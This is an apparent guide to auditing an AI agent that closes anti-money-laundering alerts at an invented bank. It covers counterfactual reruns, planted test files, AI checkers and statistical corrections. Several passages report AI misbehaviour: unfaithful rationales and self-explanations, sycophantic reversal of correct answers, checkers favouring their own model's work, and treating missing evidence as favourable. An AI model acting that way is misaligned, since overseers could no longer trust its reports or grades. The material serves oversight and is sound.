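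Planted files may also keep reviewers alert. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports research suggesting that as AI systems become more reliable, motivating people to oversee them gets harder and more expensive. At 20 minutes a file, a full-time reviewer at the invented bank would see about one wrong closure a month. Mixing 100 planted files with 3,000 real ones would add roughly four a week. If this makes reviewers search harder, the measured catch rate applies only while the planting continues.

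The difficulty of the planted files matters as much as their number. Scurich and Albright report that the usual firearms tests are deliberately easy, partly because of commercial pressure, and that examiners' error rates on them are typically 1% or less. They recommend varying the difficulty of the questions and scoring every answer. Almost half of the answers on the harder bullets in the 2023 test were "inconclusive", and leaving those out would raise the false-match rate from 19% to more than a third. A bank should likewise decide in advance how to score "cannot tell" answers. Such an answer could reasonably count as a catch if it sends the file to a second reviewer.

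A bank that plants only obvious errors will overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch, and so underestimate how many its agent makes. If reviewers catch 95% of the planted errors but only 70% of real wrong closures, and they confirm four errors in 3,000 files, the bank will estimate about 280 wrong closures in the quarter instead of 380.

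## Questioning the system about its decisions

To find out whether seasonal income really led the agent to close the landscaping firm's alert, the assurance team can change the case and run it again. Six tests cover most of what a team would want to know:

| Test | What the tester submits | Expected result | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | The same alert, several times | The same decision nearly every time | The original decision depended partly on chance |
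| Irrelevant change | The alert with a detail altered that policy ignores, such as the firm's name | The same decision | The agent reacts to wording or layout |
| Decisive change | The alert with a fact altered so that policy requires the opposite decision | The opposite decision, with matching reasons | That fact did not decide the case |
| Removed evidence | The alert without a document that the rationale cites | The agent stops citing the document, and escalates or reports the gap if nothing else fills it | The agent did not need the document it cited |
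| Altered risk score | The same evidence with a different score from an earlier system | Little change, unless policy gives the score weight | The score decided the case |
| Reversal | The evidence that the agent said would reverse its decision | The opposite decision | The agent cannot predict its own behaviour |

Someone who knows the bank's policy should write down the expected result before each test, because almost any response is easy to justify afterwards. The team also needs to test the irrelevant change as well as the decisive one, because an agent that escalates every file with an unusual edit would do well in a test that used only the decisive change.

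### Keeping everything else the same

To test the effect of a change, the team has to keep everything else the same, including the model version, the agent's instructions, the evidence, the settings, and the software that turns the model's answer into a disposition. That software can make an agent look more consistent than it is. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) describes a test program that recorded "investigate" whenever it could not find a decision in the model's answer to a compliance case. The logs did not show which decisions were defaults, so a model that kept producing unreadable answers would have appeared perfectly consistent.

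Setting the model to always choose the most likely next word reduces variation but does not guarantee identical answers. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) also warns that vendors sometimes change their systems without notice. The team can check for this by running the unaltered alert at the start and end of each session. If its results have shifted, the comparison with the altered versions is unreliable.

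The agent gathers evidence as it works, so when the team reruns a decision, it has to control what the agent's searches return. The safer method is to give the agent a copy of the bank's records as they stood on the day of the decision, and to discard any run in which it searches for something the copy lacks. A recording of the original searches is not enough, because the agent may search for something else on the next run.

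These tests belong in a copy of the live system, so that invented cases don't reach real investigators. If the agent can look up similar past cases, a test closure on the live system could also become a precedent for a real one. The team has to reset the copy between runs. Otherwise, an agent that writes a note on the customer file will find its own note in the next run.

Assurance teams should also remove the agent's original rationale from the input. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) reports an experiment in which a model checked requests to approve an expired offer. It approved 18 of 20 requests when the input included the requesting model's reasoning, and 1 of 20 when it did not. All the requests were versions of one case, but removing the rationale takes almost no effort.

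### What repetition shows

In *DFAH-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each worked through 100 made-up cases three times in July 2026. Half the cases were compliance alerts and half were problems with financial data. On average, 94–95% of the runs on a case gave its most common decision, but only 45–52% followed its most common path, meaning the same searches in the same order, with the same inputs and results.

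The difference in paths can matter even when the decision is the same. In one of the data cases, Sonnet escalated in all three runs. In one run, its search for earlier fixes found nothing, but a differently worded search in the other two found a record of 50 similar cases. If an agent's search for a customer's earlier alerts were this sensitive to wording, it could miss those alerts on some runs. The team should compare the searches as well as the decisions.

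Agents can also be consistently wrong. In another Khatchadourian experiment, two models judged a banking assistant's proposed actions in 108 situations with known right answers. One model's repeated verdicts agreed with each other 98.7% of the time but matched the rules only 54.5% of the time. The other model was less consistent, at 93.1%, but was right 82.6% of the time.

The number of repeats also affects the result. Suppose an agent closes a certain alert 90% of the time and escalates it 10% of the time. Three runs will all agree 73% of the time, but eight runs will do so only 43% of the time. A bank that reports the share of alerts with unanimous decisions will see that share fall if it adds repeats, even though the agent has not changed.

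### Five tests on the landscaping firm's alert

Suppose the invented bank runs five versions of the landscaping firm's alert 50 times each:

| Test | Change | Escalations in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | None | 15 |
| Irrelevant change | The firm has a different name | 16 |
| Decisive change | The firm is an online consultancy | 17 |
| Removed evidence | The record of what the supplier sells is missing | 14 |
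| Altered risk score | The customer's score is high instead of low | 48 |

The agent escalates the unaltered alert in 30% of runs, so comparing one run of each version could easily mislead, and the tester has to compare escalation rates instead. Even with 50 runs of each version, the rates could differ by up to about 18 percentage points through chance if the agent treats the two versions identically. With ten runs of each, they could differ by up to about 40 points.

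The new name makes no clear difference, which is the right result. Layout is worth testing too. When Khatchadourian reformatted the same banking data, one model's verdicts changed about 8 percentage points more often than another's, after allowing for ordinary variation between runs.

If seasonal income was the agent's main reason for closing the alert, changing the landscaper to a consultancy should have led to far more escalations, but the agent escalated only two more times. The true effect could be as large as 22 points, which is still too small for seasonal income to have been the main reason. Before reaching this conclusion, the tester has to check that the fact was changed everywhere it appears. If the account name still contains "Landscaping", the agent may have relied on that.

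Removing the supplier's record also made no clear difference. This is not necessarily a fault, because an invoice elsewhere in the file might contain the same information. But suppose the agent still writes in 20 of the 36 closures that the supplier sells garden machinery, and nothing left in the file supports that. Then the agent must have guessed it, perhaps from the supplier's name.

An agent may also treat missing evidence as favourable. In one *DFAH-Bench* test, two models had to decide whether an offer was still open without knowing the date. The right response was to ask for a review, but one model approved all 40 requests. The other approved 20, sent three for review and gave no usable answer for the remaining 17.

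The risk score had by far the largest effect, as it did when Chaughule and colleagues gave models identical evidence with different scores. A high score may be a good reason to escalate, but the consultancy result is more worrying because it suggests that the agent usually closes low-scoring alerts, whatever the firm does. The closure may still be right, but the rationale is unfaithful, and out-of-date scores could lead the agent to close many other alerts wrongly.

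### Results on synthetic alerts

In April 2026, *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* reported similar tests on three versions of an alert-handling system. In the simplest version, a language model received only the alert and some of the transactions. Another version also retrieved policies, customer records and past cases, which the model had to cite. The full system added counterfactual tests, which alter a fact or remove evidence to see whether the decision and reasons change.

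The main data set, SynthAML, contains 20,000 artificial alerts and more than 16 million artificial transactions, generated by a statistical model fitted to confidential records from the Danish bank Spar Nord.

| Measure | Model alone | With retrieval | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations that point to evidence the model received | 62% | 96% | 98% |
| Proper responses to removed evidence | 39% | 57% | 76% |
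| Alerts for which it found a small change that would reverse the decision | 28% | 41% | 58% |
| Escalations that were correct | 31% | 49% | 53% |
| Suspicious alerts that it escalated | 60% | 73% | 75% |

Retrieval accounts for nearly all the improvement in citations, but the response to removed evidence improved by another 19 points when the researchers added the counterfactual tests. A bank that checked only whether citations were real would have seen little difference between the last two versions.

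The researchers also compared the system with older methods. Simple threshold rules escalated 78% of suspicious alerts, slightly more than the full system, but only 18% of their escalations were correct. A machine-learning model that analysed networks of transactions escalated 71%, and 46% of its escalations were correct. The full system's advantage over that model was fairly modest.

When evidence was removed, the full system still failed to respond properly 24% of the time. To pass, it had to stop citing the missing item and adjust its decision or reasons in the expected direction. Citing a removed document is plainly a fault, and software can detect it. Keeping the same decision is harder to judge, because the remaining evidence may have been enough. A bank that runs this test should count these two outcomes separately.

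In the 58% result for reversing a decision, a change counted if it altered the verdict of a separate checking program, which used fixed rules or a simple scoring model. The result therefore does not measure how well the language model could predict its own decisions. The full system also had an advantage in these tests because similar checks were built into it. The paper defines a test of irrelevant changes but gives no result for it.

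Results may be quite different on a bank's own alerts. The researchers wrote short policy documents for the system to retrieve and generated tidy case summaries from the data. Removing one document from files like these probably removes the fact it contains. At a real bank, the same fact may also appear in an email, an old alert and the account name, and some of those copies may be wrong. The data set's labels were also closer to "suspicious" or "normal" than to a bank's dispositions, so the researchers had to convert them. They recommend trying such a system on a bank's own past alerts before using it on new ones.

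### Asking the agent why

A reviewer might ask the agent, "Why did you close this alert?" The agent has no memory of making the decision, so it generates a new answer from the text it is given, which may include the file, its earlier rationale and the wording of the question. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) describes such an explanation as a separate computation that may or may not draw on whatever produced the original answer.

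Eftekharizadeh added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This made three small models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. But when asked afterwards why they had chosen it, three of the four models tested attributed their answer to the expert in 1.8% of cases or fewer, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, which showed that healthy people also often give plausible but false explanations of their choices. An analyst's later account of why they closed a case is therefore imperfect evidence too. But a bank can rerun an agent on an altered version of the case, whereas an analyst given that version may remember the original.

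A model that criticises its own mistakes fluently may still have poor judgement. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026), six models matched three exam answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45, then explained their choices after seeing the right answers. One model mentioned stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations, and it was also the least accurate and most confident of the six. With only three exam answers, the study cannot show how common this is.

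### Challenging the decision

Reviewers who suspect a mistake may ask the system, "Are you sure?" In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) put a similar challenge to four small open models after they answered multiple-choice questions. When one of them, Qwen3-4B, could write up to 1,024 tokens in reply, it corrected 43% of its wrong answers and abandoned 14% of its right ones, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points. With a limit of 96 tokens, it corrected 12% and abandoned 8%, and its accuracy did not clearly change.

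Whether a challenge improves accuracy depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If c is the share of wrong answers it corrects and k is the share of right answers it abandons, challenging it helps only when its original accuracy is below:

c ÷ (c + k)

For Qwen3-4B with the longer replies, this is 76%. The invented bank's agent is right about 99.8% of its closures. If it responded to challenges as Qwen3-4B did, challenging all 200,000 closures would correct about 173 of the 400 wrong ones and overturn about 27,000 sound ones. An investigator would have to read about 158 reversed decisions to find one real mistake.

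Suggesting an answer is even riskier. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) asked the model Qwen2.5-7B 200 trivia questions that needed short answers. Telling it "I think that's wrong" made it abandon 71 right answers and correct only 12 wrong ones. Stating a wrong answer made it abandon 77 right ones, while stating the right answer corrected 57 errors. If a reviewer asks "Isn't this structuring?", the system may therefore agree whether or not it is.

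*SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) found that leading questions also shifted answers in the six models it tested. Telling a model not to be sycophantic (too ready to agree) sometimes made the problem worse. A safer approach is to add the relevant evidence and run the case again in a new session. Tran gave four models a retrieved sentence with questions they had repeatedly got wrong. This corrected 67–76% of the errors when the sentence contained the answer, and at most 12% when it did not.

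Newer models may be better at defending a correct judgement than these small ones. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) found that frontier models passed at least 93% of tests of whether they would report misconduct and resist pressure to act unsafely. But refusing to break a rule is different from defending a correct judgement, so a bank would have to test its own agent.

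### Asking what would reverse the decision

"What evidence would make you escalate this alert?" is a more useful question because a tester can check the answer. Suppose the agent replies that an earlier structuring alert would change its decision. The tester adds such an alert to the test copy of the case and runs it 50 times in new sessions. If the agent closes the case 35 times, the same number as without the earlier alert, its prediction was wrong.

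In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models what changes to an input would reverse their decisions. In one task, the models used a person's age and education to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000, then proposed a change that would reverse the prediction. The proposed changes worked 97% of the time on average. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the success rate fell to 36%.

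The larger changes worked partly because many were extreme. In a similar task about house prices, OpenAI's o3 gave the largest house in the data as its answer in 46% of the cases where it had to raise its estimate above a limit. A bank's agent might likewise answer that it would escalate if the landscaper wired $5 million to a sanctioned country. That is probably true, but it doesn't help explain the decision the agent made.

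Larger models are better at proposing changes to an input that would alter their own decision. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) found that, across ten open models, each doubling in size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. Asking a model to identify its main reasons first brought its edits closer to the evidence that people considered important, but made them less likely to alter the decision. The tester should therefore run each proposed change to check that it works, however sensible it sounds.

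### What the answers are good for

The agent's answers can suggest what to test. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) uses models' stated reasons as hypotheses to check by altering the case. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) examined explanations of decisions about whether two records describe the same thing, a task close to matching names against a sanctions list. Models' own explanations took few resources to produce but were much less effective than explanations found by repeatedly changing the input. Combining the two methods worked nearly as well as repeated changes alone and used fewer resources.

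A model's explanations also helped people predict its answers to altered questions in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026). Such predictions could help a tester choose which changes to try first.

Questions about gaps in the evidence are useful even if the agent has no access to its own reasoning. Hom (2026), in *AI Output*, a blog post for internal auditors, recommends asking an AI system what it assumed, what it is unsure about and what to double-check. Hom also opens the sources and personally verifies important numbers. If the agent replies that it assumed the supplier was independent of the landscaper, a reviewer can look up who owns the supplier.

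The bank can also have the agent record specific findings when it makes the decision. In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026), models recorded their assessments of the details in each alert, such as whether the date of birth matched. Their decisions followed those assessments in 98.6–100% of alerts, and a simple software check could catch the exceptions. This check shows only whether a decision fits the recorded findings, which could still be wrong.

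### Choosing cases to interrogate

The team cannot tell from the landscaping firm's alert how often the agent ignores a customer's line of business or any other decisive fact. To estimate that, the team needs to draw a random sample of closures before anyone reads the rationales. If it samples high-risk closures more heavily, it has to weight the results as it would in an ordinary review.

Suppose the team draws 60 of the 10,000 high-risk closures and 60 of the other 190,000. For each closure, it makes one decisive change to the alert and runs the altered version through the agent ten times. The agent passes if it escalates the alert at least eight times. An agent that escalates an altered alert 95% of the time has a 99% chance of passing, while one that escalates it half the time has a 5% chance.

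The agent fails on 15 of the high-risk alerts and 6 of the others, or 17.5% of the 120 cases. Weighting by the size of each group gives a failure rate of about 11%, with a 95% range of roughly 5% to 20%. The 120 cases are enough for a usable estimate because failures are far more common than wrong closures.

The 11% is an estimate of how often the agent would not reliably escalate a closed case if a decisive fact were different. It is not the share of closures that were wrong. The result also depends on which facts the team changes, so the team needs a fixed rule for choosing them, such as changing the fact given as the main reason in each rationale.

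The team should also run each alert ten times with an irrelevant change. If the agent usually escalates that version too, passing the decisive test shows little about whether it noticed the important fact. This brings the total to 2,400 runs on the same 120 alerts. More runs would measure the agent's behaviour on those alerts more precisely, but the team would need more alerts to narrow the range much.

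The team won't be able to test some closures, perhaps because the bank lost the evidence or because no single change would require escalation. The team should report these separately, as it would in an ordinary review.

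## Using AI to check every output

An AI checker, a language model that grades another AI system's outputs, could read all 200,000 of the invented bank's closures. Some firms that sell or advise on such tools argue that banks can therefore stop relying on samples. *AI-Enabled Continuous Monitoring and Continuous Auditing* (2026), from the consultancy Crowe, tells financial-crime auditors that they can now give the board results for complete populations instead of estimates.

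### The case for full coverage

The strongest argument for checking every output with AI is that people read so few files. Lorikeet's *Compliance-Focused Quality Monitoring for Financial-Services Support* (2026), a vendor's guide, says human reviewers typically read 2–5% of customer-support tickets, days after the event. If the invented bank's team read 5% of closures at random, about 380 of the 400 wrong ones would stay closed. An AI checker could read them all within hours, so a fault that began on Monday morning might show up as a cluster of flags that afternoon. It also applies the same written standard to every file, which two tired analysts may not do. Lorikeet charges about $0.27 to $0.30 a ticket, so checking 200,000 closures at that price would cost up to $60,000 a quarter, though an alert probably takes more reading than a support ticket.

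These are good arguments for using AI to find mistakes, but weaker arguments against sampling, because a sample can be used to estimate the total number of errors, including those outside it. Lorikeet points out that a team reading one ticket in 25 will usually miss an error that occurs once in 500. That is true of any particular error, but one closure in 25 is 8,000 files, which would contain about 16 wrong closures. Aveni's *The Defence Brief*, written for another vendor, claims that a 3% sample is less likely to reveal a systemic problem in an AI agent's work than in a human team's, because AI errors cluster around particular triggers. But a random 3% sample from the whole quarter would contain about 12 of the 400 wrong closures whether or not they cluster.

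Full coverage is clearly better for tests with definite answers. Crowe's examples include checking whether the bank filed its currency transaction reports on time and whether its screening software works against the official sanctions list. Ordinary software can run many of these tests on every record. Deciding whether the agent should have closed an alert takes judgement, so the bank needs a person or a language model to grade the agent's decision.

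*Co-Investigator AI* describes an AI checker, already in live use, that grades each draft of a suspicious activity report as soon as another agent has written it. If the checker finds a problem, an investigator reviews the draft.

Grading everything removes sampling error but leaves the checker's own errors. Suppose the invented bank's checker flags 3,000 closures, of which 300 are wrong and 2,700 are sound, and misses another 100 wrong ones. Its verdicts are right 98.6% of the time, while a checker that passed every file would be right 99.8% of the time. If the bank reported the share of closures flagged as its error rate, it would report 1.5% instead of the true 0.2%.

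### Agreement with experts

In some tests on finance and law, AI checkers agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), professionals wrote criteria for good answers to realistic questions. Two experts and several AI models then judged whether answers to 101 of the questions met each criterion. The two best models had an average kappa (agreement beyond chance) of about 0.60 with the experts, compared with 0.59 between the experts.

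That result partly reflects how much the experts disagreed. In *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), which covered tasks in finance, consulting, physics and chemistry, experts agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.91. The best AI checker scored 78% on a measure that combined accuracy with a penalty for favouring particular models. More reasoning effort generally improved the checkers' agreement with people but also made them more biased.

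Claims of high agreement between AI checkers and human experts need a close look. *AppellateGen* (2026) compared an AI checker with four legal experts on 50 appeal cases and called a kappa of 0.45 on the outcome "substantial", though it is moderate by the usual convention. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025) reports kappas of 0.64 to 0.84 in tests with three finance professionals, but describes them as averages across pairs of experts, so they may show how well the experts agreed with one another rather than with the AI.

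In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), three AI models each wrote a judgment for the qualifying exam of the Polish chamber that hears public procurement appeals. The examiners gave them 8, 30 and 37 points out of 100. GPT-4o, which had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, gave the same texts 85, 90 and 88. The largest gap was in the use of legal provisions, for which the examiners gave every text 0 and GPT-4o gave each 28. The sample was small, the examiners knew that AI had written the texts, and GPT-4o is now old. The result is still worrying, because a bank needs its checker to catch fluent writing that cites the wrong rule.

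Newer models would probably do better on all these tests. But a bank's task is harder in one respect. Experts wrote separate criteria for each question in *PRBench* and *ProfBench*, while nobody writes criteria for each of 200,000 alerts. The checker has to detect without them that the Christmas tree seller wired money to a jewellery dealer.

### Favouritism and wording

AI checkers tend to be lenient towards their own work, even when the criteria are objective. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models whether computer code would pass certain tests, then compared their answers with the real results. GPT-5 was the most accurate checker, with 97% of its verdicts correct. But when code failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as code from an unrelated model. Other models showed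 much smaller effects, and a few showed none. On a different set of objective instructions, a majority vote of five models from different families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every AI checker ranked its own answer more favourably than outside checkers did. Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias. A bank should therefore avoid using the same model as both agent and checker, and preferably avoid using two models from the same family.

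Checkers can also change their verdicts when somebody rephrases the request. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two prompts with the same meaning on ten questions and two checkers, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 cases. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 checkers and allowed for how often each one disagreed with itself on identical requests. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and by far the most on the task that used ordered grades. This favours asking a checker whether a closure was right or wrong over asking it for a score out of ten.

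An AI checker may respond too little to a change that should alter its verdict. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers reversed the meaning of the grading criterion and left the conversation and answer unchanged. The verdict should have reversed every time, but it did in only 17% of cases with one model and 32% with another. A language model wrote the reversed criteria, so a few may have been faulty, although the researchers checked them by hand. A bank can run a similar test cheaply by reversing a rule in the checker's copy of the policy and grading the same closures again.

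### Checkers that make the same mistakes

Choosing a checker from another company reduces favouritism, but the two models may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even if they came from different companies.

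When used as checkers, the models overrated weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given. They underrated stronger models by marking right answers wrong. A bank that checks a strong agent with a cheaper, weaker model could therefore get many false flags and still miss the mistakes that both make.

More recent evidence supports this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined two "decision models", which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The study compared each one's 84 most confident errors in grading essays, dialogues and other texts with the grades three ordinary language models had given the same items. The language models repeated the first decision model's errors 96% of the time and the second's 87% of the time. If the errors had been independent, the figures would have been about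 50% and 48%. More expensive language models repeated slightly fewer errors.

None of these were compliance tasks, and the human graders had often disagreed on the items in question, so some of the "errors" may have been defensible. The results are still discouraging, because combining several checkers' grades was never significantly more accurate than using the best checker alone, and sending uncertain items to a second checker mainly saved money.

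Suppose the invented bank adds a second checker, which also misses 100 of the 400 wrong closures. If the two checkers made mistakes independently, only about 25 wrong closures would get past both, but if the second repeats 90% of the first's misses, 90 will.

Those 90 can go unread if a panel of AI checkers decides which items people see. Naik, Dintakurthi and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML*, propose such a panel for testing new versions of anti-money-laundering systems before release. They choose the checkers by comparing them with human decisions, including on rare offences and damaged documents, and send an item to a person when the checkers disagree or have low confidence. This uses reviewers' time well, but Rao and Callison-Burch found that shared errors were most common where the first decision model was most confident. The bank therefore also needs people to read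 a random sample of the closures that every checker confidently passed.

A checker can share the agent's information as well as its habits. Like a human reviewer, it needs access to the bank's own records, not only the evidence the agent collected. If it also sees the customer's risk score, it may just follow the score, as happened with the judge that Chaughule and colleagues audited. A checker can also repeat a mistake in the bank's records. Lorikeet concedes that its product may approve a false statement because the source is wrong.

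### Correcting the grades with a human sample

The bank can combine the checker's grades on every closure with human decisions on a random sample. The formula is:

estimated error rate = (1/N) Σ ŷᵢ + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)

Here ŷᵢ is 1 if the checker flagged closure i and 0 if not, and yᵢ is 1 if people found the closure wrong and 0 if right. The first sum covers all N closures, and the second covers the n files that people read. The first term is therefore the error rate based on the checker's flags, and the second corrects it by the average gap between the human and AI verdicts.

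Suppose people read a random sample of 3,000 of the bank's closures. On average, the checker will have flagged 45 of them, and people will find 6 wrong. The correction is (6 − 45) ÷ 3,000, or −1.3%. Adding it to the checker's 1.5% flag rate gives the true error rate of 0.2%.

Machine-learning researchers call this prediction-powered inference, after *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). Survey statisticians have used the same formula since the 1970s and call it the "difference estimator". *Prediction-Powered Inference* acknowledges this, and Mozer (2026) explains the equivalence in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*. The estimate is right on average no matter how bad the checker is. The bank also does not need to know what share of wrong closures the checker catches, which it would need to know for the Rogan-Gladen correction.

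The method works only if people read a random sample of the same closures that the checker graded, though, and their verdicts have to be right. The bank must use one version of the checker throughout and must not have tuned it on the files in the sample. If some closures were more likely to be selected than others, the bank must weight each file, as in an ordinary stratified sample.

A single correction for the whole bank can also mislead when the bank compares groups. Suppose the checker overstates the error rate by 2 percentage points on trade alerts and by 0.5 points on cash alerts. Subtracting the same average from both leaves the difference between them wrong by 1.5 points. Mozer shows that reading more files does not shrink this kind of error, so the team has to calculate a separate correction for each group.

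### When the correction saves work

The method saves human work only if the checker's verdicts are close to the human ones. Under random sampling, the variance of the estimated rate is:

(1 − n/N) × S² ÷ n

where S² is the variance of yᵢ − ŷᵢ across all closures. Using human verdicts alone, S² would be the variance of yᵢ. When errors are rare, the corrected estimate is therefore more precise only if the checker makes fewer mistakes than the agent did.

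The invented bank's checker fails this test, making 2,800 mistakes compared with the agent's 400. With 3,000 human-read files, the standard error of the estimated total is about 160 wrong closures if the bank ignores the checker and about 430 if it uses the formula. If the checker instead caught 380 of the 400 wrong closures and flagged only 100 sound ones, the bank would need only about 900 human-read files to match the precision it gets from 3,000 without the checker.

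A later version, called PPI++, limits the damage from a poor checker by giving its grades a weight, λ:

estimated error rate = (1/n) Σ yᵢ + λ × [(1/N) Σ ŷᵢ − (1/n) Σ ŷᵢ]

The sums divided by n cover the files people read, and the sum divided by N covers all closures. Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula, and at 0 the checker has no effect. For the invented bank, the best value is about 0.1, which makes sense because only one flag in ten is right. Using that value saves about 7% of the reading.

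Even a better design may not greatly reduce the human grading needed. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites an earlier result that if a checker is only as accurate as the model it grades, such corrections can at best halve the number of human verdicts needed. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 human-graded items for its software, but a bank needs far more, because at the bank's error rate, 15 random closures would contain no errors 97% of the time.

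### Flagged and unflagged closures

The bank can get more from its checker by using the flags to decide which files people read. This is two-stage review, in which the checker grades everything and people then read a random sample from each group. Suppose the team reads 1,000 files:

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Closures | 3,000 | 197,000 |
| Files people read | 300 | 700 |
| Wrong closures they find | 30 | 0 |
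| Estimated wrong closures | 300 | 0 |
| Range at 95% confidence | 210 to 420 | 0 to 840 |

The estimated total is 300. The weighted form of the difference estimator, which *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) sets out for official surveys, gives the same answer. It starts with the 3,000 flags and subtracts 10 closures for each of the 270 flagged files that turned out to be sound.

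The zero in the unflagged column is weak evidence that the checker caught most of the wrong closures. A clean sample of 700 is consistent with an error rate of up to about 0.43%, or 840 wrong closures in a group this large. The checker may have caught every wrong closure, or only 300 out of 1,140, about a quarter. In fact it missed 100, and a sample of 700 has a 70% chance of containing none of them.

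If the bank wants to correct as many bad decisions as possible, people should read the other 2,700 flagged files. They would find one wrong closure in every ten files, or about one every three hours, compared with one in every 500 files without the checker. This is the best reason to have an AI checker. The operating team can read these files, since doing so amounts to reopening doubtful cases.

The assurance team should spend most of its additional time on the unflagged closures, because the bank knows least about them. Reading 2,300 more on top of the original 700 and finding no errors would lower the limit there from 840 to about 200. Finding one error would still lower it to about 310. The team can choose more of these files from high-risk customers, as long as it weights the results accordingly.

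Reviewers' mistakes matter most in this group. Epping and Caplin (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, found that people missed fewer rare cases when their feedback contained a balanced mix of cases and they could give a probability instead of answering yes or no. If the bank's reviewers catch only 70% of wrong closures, the limit of 840 rises to about 1,200. The team should therefore shuffle flagged and unflagged files together and hide the checker's verdict, so that reviewers don't check a file less carefully because the AI has passed it.

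## Turning sample results into decisions

Suppose a bank's assurance team reads a random sample of an AI agent's closures and confirms that nine were wrong, when the bank can accept four. The agent's owner argues that three were borderline and blames two more on bad data. By the end of the meeting, those five have been excluded from the count, so the agent passes with four.

To prevent this, the bank needs to write down, before anyone opens a file, what each result will lead to. It also needs to settle in advance how to count borderline cases and data faults. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation paper, likewise favors thresholds that a firm sets before it sees the outputs.

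### Setting the rule

The tolerable error rate should depend on severity. The bank might accept wrong closures in up to 0.5% of cases, missing evidence in up to 3% and small faults in the record in up to 10%. For a few kinds of error, a single case should be enough to stop the agent. For example, if a fixed gate is meant to prevent the agent from closing any alert with a sanctions match, one such closure proves that the gate has failed.

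With perfect reviewers, a sample of 2,630 files could contain up to seven wrong closures and still support a rate below 0.5%. If reviewers catch only 70% of wrong closures, a true rate of 0.5% looks like 0.35%, and the limit drops to four. The bank's rule might then be:

| Confirmed wrong closures in 2,630 files | What they suggest | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | The error rate is below 0.5% | The agent continues, and the team looks for the cause of each error |
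| 5 to 14 | The evidence is inconclusive | People decide the high-risk alerts until the team has found the causes and a fresh sample passes |
| 15 or more | The error rate is above 0.5% | The bank returns to the agent's previous version or stops automatic closures |

An agent with a 0.2% error rate falls in the first row about 69% of the time and in the second row nearly all the rest of the time. An agent with a 1% error rate reaches the third row about 82% of the time.

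The bank has to be able to carry out the responses. About seven full-time people could handle the high-risk alerts, where most of the agent's mistakes are, but handling all 200,000 alerts would take about 140. A bank with no older version to return to and no spare staff will be tempted to ignore its own rule. The Financial Stability Board's paper includes similar intermediate steps, such as restricting an AI system to lower-risk work until concerns ease, and describes many of them as temporary.

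### From one error to every case it touched

When a sample passes, the assurance team still has to decide what to do about the errors in it. If a human analyst misreads a figure once, correcting the file may be enough. But an AI agent tends to repeat its mistakes, so whatever caused it to close one case wrongly has probably affected others.

Suppose a reviewer finds that the agent closed an alert after its search for the customer's earlier alerts came back empty, when the customer had three. The team could proceed like this:

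1. Run the alert again with the same empty search result, and then with the correct one. If the agent escalates only the second version, the failed search probably caused the error.
2. Search the logs for every closure where the search came back empty but the bank's records show earlier alerts.
3. Extend the search back to the last date on which the team can show that the fault was absent, even if that was in an earlier quarter.
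4. Reopen the affected alerts.
5. Repair the fault, then check a fresh sample of later closures.

The log search finds 620 closures from two days in August and another 40 from a day in March that nobody had noticed. Reading all 660 would take 220 hours. If that is too slow, the bank can run them through the repaired agent and have people start with the ones it now escalates. Suppose there are 90 of these, and people confirm that 45 were wrongly closed. The team then reads a random 100 of the other 570 and finds no errors. As many as 15 wrong closures could remain, so the bank has to decide whether finding them is worth another 157 hours.

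Reviewing past decisions in this way is called a look-back. The bank needs investigators ready before the look-back begins, because reopening 45 alerts at once could create many filing deadlines in the same month.

Some causes are harder to search for. If the agent closes the alert in only 5 of 50 reruns, the error was partly due to chance, but the agent may still be wrongly closing about a tenth of similar alerts. The team then has to decide which facts of the case make another alert similar, and read a random sample of the alerts that share them.

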